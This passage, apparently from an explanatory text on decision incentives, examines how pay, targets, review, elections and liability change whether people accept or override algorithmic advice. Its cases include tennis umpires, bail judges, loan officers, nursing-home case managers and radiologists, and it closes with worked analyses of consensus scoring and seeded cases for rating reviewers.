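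If people on fixed pay give good advice less weight than people paid for results, as they did in the apartment experiment, then studies with fixed pay will exaggerate how much employees with something at stake would underuse advice. The exaggeration is probably modest, because Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers earned money for accuracy and still overruled the AI too often, and points made no clear difference in the dots experiments. But an employer who reads that people ignore good advice should check how those people were paid before offering her own staff a bonus for agreeing.

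## Where do workplaces reward or punish disagreement with automated advice?

An employer can reward agreement with an aid without offering a bonus for it. A target, an audit, a lawsuit or an angry crowd can make the penalty for a wrong decision larger or smaller depending on what the aid recommended. Extra paperwork also penalizes disagreement slightly, as when Beck and colleagues' annotators had to type in a correction whenever they rejected the AI's figure.

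Most of the workplace incentives below change one or two of the four payoffs in the baggage screener's table, so we can predict which error should become more common. Researchers have measured how people responded to some of these incentives, but for others there is good evidence that the incentive exists and none of its effect.

| Who decides | What changes in the payoff table | Error that should become more common | Evidence |
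|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis umpires under video review | "Disagrees, wrong" costs more, mainly for "out" calls | Calling a ball in when it was out | Behaviour measured |
| Bail judges given a lenient recommendation | "Agrees, wrong" costs less | Releasing someone who then offends | Behaviour measured |
| Bail judges just before an election | "Disagrees, wrong" costs more after advice to detain | Detaining someone needlessly | Behaviour measured |
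| Loan officers scored on approvals | Approving pays more, whatever the aid advises | Approving a bad loan | Behaviour measured |
| Nursing-home case managers with a target | Both "disagrees" cells pay less | Leaving the algorithm's mistakes uncorrected | Incentive only |
| Hospital doctors who must discuss discharge dates | Both "disagrees" cells cost some time | Leaving the algorithm's mistakes uncorrected | Incentive only |
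| Radiologists who fear a lawsuit | "Disagrees, wrong" costs more after an alarm | Ordering needless follow-up tests | Incentive only |

### Umpires who can be overruled in public

Top tennis tournaments began to review calls in 2006 with Hawk-Eye, a camera system that works out where a ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm. A player who disputes a call can request a review, and the Hawk-Eye result replaces the umpire's call if the two differ. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, compared umpires' initial calls at seven tournaments without review and 28 with it. The cameras had been recording for broadcasters before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could count mistakes in both periods.

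An umpire makes the call before seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so she can't copy it. Because Hawk-Eye is almost always right, the only way to avoid being overruled is to be right. Review should therefore work much like extra pay for accuracy, except that wrongly calling a ball out has different consequences from wrongly calling it in. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, which can't be resumed if a player proves the call wrong. The umpire then has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, often in front of an angry player and crowd.

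| Per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Called in, actually out | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Called out, actually in | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All initial errors | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Errors left after challenges | 13.9 | 9.0 |

After controlling for differences between matches and shots, the researchers find that total initial errors fell by 1.1 per 100 calls, which could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that umpires shifted from wrongly calling balls out to wrongly calling them in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm out, the share that umpires wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 40 mm inside the line, the share they wrongly called out fell by about 6 points on average.

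The February 2025 version of the paper also estimates how much umpires wanted to avoid being overruled, using a model in which attention takes effort. Umpires behaved as if wrong "out" calls mattered 37% more to them than before. If an umpire used to call a ball out whenever she was more than 50% sure, she would now need to be about 58% sure. The tour didn't use Hawk-Eye to rate umpires in those years, and a leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. Embarrassment and arguments on court may have been enough to cause the change.

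One other possible explanation is that umpires in doubt called the ball in because that mistake was more likely to get fixed. Challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls. But events within matches suggest that being overruled mattered in itself. After a review reversed an "out" call, umpires were more likely to call later close balls in, and this response was about 9 points larger than the opposite response to a reversed "in" call. A review that upheld an "out" call had a smaller effect than one that reversed it.

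The comparison between periods has weaknesses too. Nearly all the tournaments without review took place earlier, and the data don't identify the umpires. When Almog and colleagues compared only events held both with and without review, the shift between the two kinds of error was about a third smaller and could have been due to chance.

If umpires had kept making the same calls, challenges would have left 10.2 errors per 100 close balls. In fact 9.0 remained, so review did better than a forecast based on the old calls would have predicted. This comparison treats the two types of error as equally bad. If one type is more than about four times as bad as the other, and people shift towards the worse one, the forecast would be too optimistic. A hospital that introduced automated review of diagnoses could easily face this problem.

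### Judges who get cover from a recommendation

*Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023) summarises a natural experiment with Kentucky judges deciding on bail. At first, the judges saw only an algorithm's risk score for each defendant. From June 2011 they also saw a recommendation, but only for defendants whose score was below a cutoff. The prediction stayed the same, so a change in decisions below the cutoff would have to come from the recommendation.

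Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The proposed explanation is that a judge takes less of the blame for a bad release if the algorithm recommended leniency. In slides, Albright calls this "cover".

Cover reduces a judge's penalty for wrongly following a recommendation, whereas the fine in McLaughlin and Spiess's model increases the penalty for wrongly defying one. Suppose a bad release is three times as bad for the judge as a needless detention. Without cover, she releases defendants whose risk of offending she puts at 25% or less. If a lenient recommendation removes a third of the blame for a bad release, that limit rises to 33%. She can then be expected to detain fewer people needlessly and release more people who go on to offend.

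Cover also has a stronger effect than a fine of the same size. If v is the amount that cover takes off the cost of wrongly agreeing, being right is still worth Δ when the aid is right, but only Δ − v when the aid is wrong. The ratio γ is therefore

γ = 1 − v/Δ

A fine for wrong overrides must equal Δ to halve γ, which doubles the evidence a person needs before she overrides the aid. Cover has the same effect at half of Δ, and at Δ it makes her agree every time. An employer who promises that nobody will get into trouble for following the system may therefore discourage overrides more than one who punishes wrong overrides.

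The Kentucky evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Judges might also follow a recommendation because they read it as what the court system expects, or because following it is easier. In the abstract on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's page for the paper, Albright makes the claim more cautiously than in the 2025 version, attributing the effect to a change in "the cost of certain decisions" without mentioning liability.

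Elections provide a second test of blame because they temporarily make a judge's mistakes more public. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct barely changed, so many of the additional people detained probably would not have committed any if released. The additional detentions may also have been too few to affect the total.

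In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. Those judges would have made better decisions by following the algorithm, whether it recommended release or detention. But an election pushes judges only towards detention, and does so equally whether they override well or badly.

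### Loan officers who have to keep approving

Loans take months to go bad, so a lender that wants to rate its staff sooner needs another measure. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender in China where the number of approvals was a key measure for the department. A large screen in the meeting room displayed everyone's progress. The lender's AI recommends whether to approve each application and on what terms, and a loan officer then interviews the applicant for about half an hour and decides. The study covered 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

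Paying loan officers a bonus for each approval rewards them for overriding the AI when it advises rejection and for agreeing with it when it advises approval. Officers have a cutoff for each kind of advice, which is how strong the evidence that a loan will go bad must be before they reject it. The bonus raises both cutoffs by the same amount. The gap between them doesn't change, so an ideal officer would still give the AI's advice the right weight but would approve too many loans.

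The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans in the sample. That fits the incentive, but the lender had brought officers back partly to reach customers whom the AI couldn't judge well. Because the lender may not keep records of rejected applicants, nobody can calculate how often officers accepted the AI's advice to reject.

Chen and colleagues estimate that officers' changes to the AI's recommendations raised profit by an average of 0.2% of the amount lent, but made about 43% of loans less profitable. The changes were worth about 0.7 percentage points less when an officer was behind colleagues on approvals. Loans to borrowers from the officer's home town did one percentage point worse. Officers did better than average when their notes mentioned information that the AI lacked, such as a family's willingness to help with repayments.

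On 1 July 2024 the lender began basing half of each officer's score on the number of approvals and half on the default rate of loans approved in the previous 12 months. After the change, information about family support and business prospects became more valuable, and home-town ties no longer clearly reduced profit. Pressure from colleagues did more damage than before, perhaps because approvals still made up half the score.

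Officers also seem to have given the AI less weight when their pay depended more on defaults. Their changes did more harm on loans to people who also owed money elsewhere, where the AI should have had an advantage, and on loans for which the officer asked for documents the AI had already processed. The researchers call this algorithm aversion. Similarly, the fact-checkers who were paid for accuracy still overrated their own evidence. But officers may have asked for documents just to be diligent, and neither measure records how much weight they gave the AI.

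The before-and-after comparison has no control group, and the lender separated its lending and sales departments at around the same time. In slides published by the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research (ABFER (2026)), a discussant raises the more basic problem that nobody observed what the AI's terms would have earned. The researchers assumed that borrowers would have defaulted equally often under those terms, although officers lent more than the AI advised, for longer and at lower interest rates.

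The new rule still doesn't measure accuracy directly. The lender eventually learns of a wrong approval when the borrower defaults, but it can't tell whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An officer's only penalty for turning away a good borrower is missing out on the points for an approval, so the equal split in effect sets the payoff ratio U. That ratio may not match what the two errors cost the lender.

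*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), a separate lending experiment, examines what loan officers need to override an algorithm well. It varied how much information evaluators had about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, but the effect of disagreement was nonlinear.

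In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said the algorithm was already very accurate, and the gains came from a few cases where evaluators corrected its mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they overrode the algorithm because its stated reasons seemed to contradict each other. Showing them the rationale didn't increase overrides much, but it helped them choose better which recommendations to override. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals.

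The experiment varied what evaluators could see, and nobody was paid to disagree, although the article presents the study as evidence that officers decide better when someone encourages them to question the AI. In signal detection terms, the rationale seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, while a bonus for overriding would mainly have made them more willing to reject either. Wang and colleagues also found that differences between how the people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results. A lender that paid for overrides in the hope of repeating the study's success would therefore be rewarding disagreement, which did not itself improve results.

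### Targets, meetings and lawsuits

The clearest documented case of pressure to agree comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group that manages nursing-home care for health plans. Its algorithm predicts how many days each patient will need in a nursing home. According to an Ars Technica report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the company told case managers in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days, then narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. Case managers who missed the target could be disciplined or fired. One former employee said the company fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

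This penalty is close to an agreement bonus, because it depends on the distance from the prediction and not on what the patient needed. If a case manager cares more about keeping her job than about getting one patient's stay right, the bonus is effectively larger than Δ, and the model predicts that she will always follow the algorithm.

The target is also tight. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, describe a patient whose predicted stay was 16.6 days, and one per cent of that is about four hours. The company presumably averaged over many patients, but that would leave little more room. For twenty patients with the same prediction, the predicted stays would total 332 days, and the target would allow a deviation of 3.3 days. A case manager who gave one patient five extra days would have to cut almost two days in total from the other patients' stays.

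naviHealth told KFF Health News that the algorithm is not used to make coverage decisions and that its predictions "are estimates only". Even if nobody has to deny coverage because of an estimate, staff who can lose their jobs for departing from it have a strong reason to treat it as a limit. The award entry for STAT's investigation, the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, says that employees felt this pressure even when patients obviously still needed care.

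The target's effect on patients is less clear. The patient in Ross and Herman's report lost her coverage after a medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate, but the AI Incident Database's *NaviHealth* page dates a matching case to 2019, before the documented targets. The page also lists an allegation that the algorithm had a 90% error rate. If that figure counts denials reversed on appeal, it overstates the error rate for all patients, because people are more likely to appeal a denial that looks wrong. A proper test would compare lengths of stay and readmissions before and after the company tightened the target, but none seems to have been published.

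Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, has a much milder arrangement. Its teams compare the doctor's expected discharge date with an AI's prediction of when the patient will be ready, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). When the two differ, the teams discuss the gap, partly to prevent unnecessarily long stays. A doctor can avoid that discussion by choosing a date close to the AI's, so disagreeing takes some of her time whether or not she is right.

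Unlike a form, which only takes time, the discussion may be worth the effort, because colleagues may know why a patient isn't ready and talking about the case can make the final decision more accurate. To see whether doctors were just avoiding meetings, the hospital could ask them for a date before showing them the AI's prediction, then check how often they move towards it without a new medical reason.

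Juries may penalize radiologists who disagree with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which over 1,300 laypeople judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Four of the five versions of the story mentioned AI. Participants were harsher on the radiologist if the AI had found what she missed. AZmed, which sells such software, reports in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 72.9% judged against her in that case.

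When the AI had also missed the abnormality, its agreement gave the radiologist little protection, according to the notes of the podcast Code & Cure. The jurors therefore added a penalty for wrongly dismissing an alarm but barely reduced the penalty for missing an abnormality when the AI had missed it too. Like any one-sided penalty, this moves only one cutoff, the one for acting on an alarm. A radiologist who expected such a jury should order more follow-up tests when the AI raises an alarm, including for many false alarms, but shouldn't trust the AI more when it raises none.

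AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were less severe when told how often the AI was wrong. That is reasonable, because a juror who hears only about the one correct alarm can't know how many false alarms the doctor has to dismiss.

A smaller follow-up suggests that jurors also care how the doctor reached her answer. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) describes mock jurors considering a patient with brain damage whose radiologist had missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. The radiologist read the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, first without the AI and again after the flag. The article reports that nearly 75% of the 282 participants thought she had failed in her duty of care after one reading, compared with 53% after two.

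If the chance of losing a lawsuit falls in the same proportion, the extra reading cuts the expected penalty for wrongly dismissing an alarm by almost 30%. Like an independence bonus, this rewards the radiologist for examining the case herself, although she benefits only when she is wrong and someone sues. It also shares the bonus's weakness, because a radiologist who opens the scan for two seconds before looking at the AI's result still has a record of two readings.

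Both experiments measured how jurors responded to a story, but not whether radiologists change their decisions because they expect jurors to respond that way, and most missed findings never reach a court.

### Scoring people when nobody knows the answer

Loan officers find out about their mistakes late. Many people who label examples for training AI systems (data annotators) or decide whether posts break a platform's rules (content reviewers) never find out about theirs, because no later event settles whether a comment was sarcastic or a post counted as harassment. An employer who has to rate these workers can easily compare their answers with a model's or with each other's, because the log already contains both.

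If reviewers see the model's suggestion before deciding, scoring them by how often they match it gives them an agreement bonus and no accuracy pay. Δ is then zero, so any bonus would lead an ideal decision maker to copy the suggestion every time. The employer would see perfect scores and might conclude that the model was excellent, even though the reviewers had stopped checking it.

Comparing reviewers with each other can be safer. Suppose a reviewer earns 10 cents whenever her yes-or-no answer matches that of a colleague who hasn't seen the model's suggestion. The colleague is right 85% of the time, and his errors are independent of hers and the model's. A right answer then earns her 8.5 cents on average and a wrong one 1.5 cents. Being right earns her 7 cents more whatever the model suggested, so the payment doesn't favour agreeing or disagreeing with it.

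This no longer holds if the colleague also sees the suggestion and sometimes copies it. Suppose he copies it in a share q of cases and uses his own judgement in the rest. When the suggestion is wrong, a reviewer who corrects it matches him with probability 0.85 × (1 − q), and one who repeats the mistake matches him the rest of the time. Being right is now worth 10 × [0.7(1 − q) + q] cents when the suggestion is right but only 10 × [0.7(1 − q) − q] cents when it is wrong.

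If he copies the model a quarter of the time, those values are 7.75 and 2.75 cents, and the reviewer needs almost three times as much evidence before overriding the model earns her more than agreeing with it. In the worked example with the 80% accurate aid, she would correct 5 or 6 of its 200 errors instead of 38. Once he copies more than about 41% of the time, she earns more by repeating the model's mistake, even if she is sure it is one. Her copying then gives him a reason to copy more, since his pay depends on matching her.

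Consensus scores can also rank good reviewers below bad ones. If an expert who is right 95% of the time works independently of a colleague who is right 85% of the time, their answers would match in only about 82% of cases. Two people who both copy the model would match each other every time. The employer would rate the expert as less reliable than the two copiers, and might send her for retraining.

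An employer can avoid the copying problem by hiding the suggestion from the people whose answers are used for comparison, much as Berger and colleagues did when they had a second person settle disagreements without seeing the advice. Hiding it doesn't help when a case misleads most people in the same way. If nearly everyone misreads a regional expression as an insult, a reviewer who knows the expression loses money by labelling it correctly.

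### Paying for accuracy on seeded cases

A *seeded case* is an unmarked case with a known answer that the employer mixes into the ordinary work. The projected threats in airport X-ray images are an example. If reviewers can't tell which cases are seeded, paying for accuracy on those cases gives them a reason to be accurate on all of them. Each payment has to be larger because only seeded cases earn one. If one case in twenty is seeded, the employer has to pay $2 per right answer on seeded cases to make the average case worth 10 cents. The total cost is the same as paying 10 cents for every right answer, but reviewers' earnings vary more from week to week.

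The choice of seeded cases matters as much as the payment. An employer checking whether reviewers catch the aid's errors will be tempted to seed many of them, because random cases contain so few. To estimate how often a reviewer corrects the errors of a 93% accurate aid, within about 10 percentage points, the employer needs up to about 96 cases that the aid got wrong. The employer would have to seed almost 1,400 random cases to include that many, but only 96 if it deliberately selected cases the aid got wrong.

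But if the employer also pays for accuracy on cases selected to include many of the aid's errors, the payment becomes a hidden bonus for correct overrides. Suppose the aid is right 80% of the time in ordinary work, but wrong in half the seeded cases. Each of its errors is then four times as likely to be seeded as each of its right answers. On average, being right is worth four times as much when the aid is wrong as when it is right, equivalent to a correct-override bonus of 3Δ. In the worked example, that bonus is just large enough to make an ideal decision maker ignore the aid.

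| Seeded cases | Pay for a right answer when the aid is right | Pay for a right answer when the aid is wrong | Ideal user's accuracy in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | $2.00 | $2.00 | 81.4% |
| Half are the aid's errors | $2.00 | $2.00 | 69.1% |
| Half are the aid's errors, pay adjusted | $3.20 | $0.80 | 81.4% |

The adjustment multiplies the payment for each type of case by that type's share of ordinary work divided by its share of the seeded cases. If the aid is right in 80% of ordinary cases but only 50% of seeded ones, a $2 payment for a case where the aid is right becomes $2 × 0.8/0.5 = $3.20. Alternatively, the employer can use the aid's errors to measure how well people catch them and base pay on a separate random selection of cases.

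A bonus based only on catching fictional threats would pay screeners to send every bag to the second search, so the employer also needs to count needless searches of harmless bags. If the software adds a fictional bomb after the explosives detection system has analysed the bag, the system will never flag it. Screeners who learn from their scores will then see the system miss every fictional bomb, and will come to trust it less than they should when it doesn't flag a bag.

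Seeding also fails if reviewers recognise the seeded cases, perhaps because the same ones keep returning or colleagues pass on the answers. Reviewers can then take care over those cases and copy the aid on the rest. If the seeded cases are chosen at random, an employer can check for this by comparing how often each reviewer agrees with the aid on seeded and unseeded work. The rates should be about the same, so a much higher rate on unseeded work suggests that the reviewer can tell which cases are seeded.

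Employers also need a source for the known answers. A lender can reuse old loan applications once it knows whether the borrower repaid, but only those it approved. A platform can ask a panel of experienced reviewers to rule on a sample of posts, but the answers then depend on the panel's judgment. If the panel saw the model's suggestions before ruling and tended to accept them, paying workers to match the panel's answers would again reward them for agreeing with the model.
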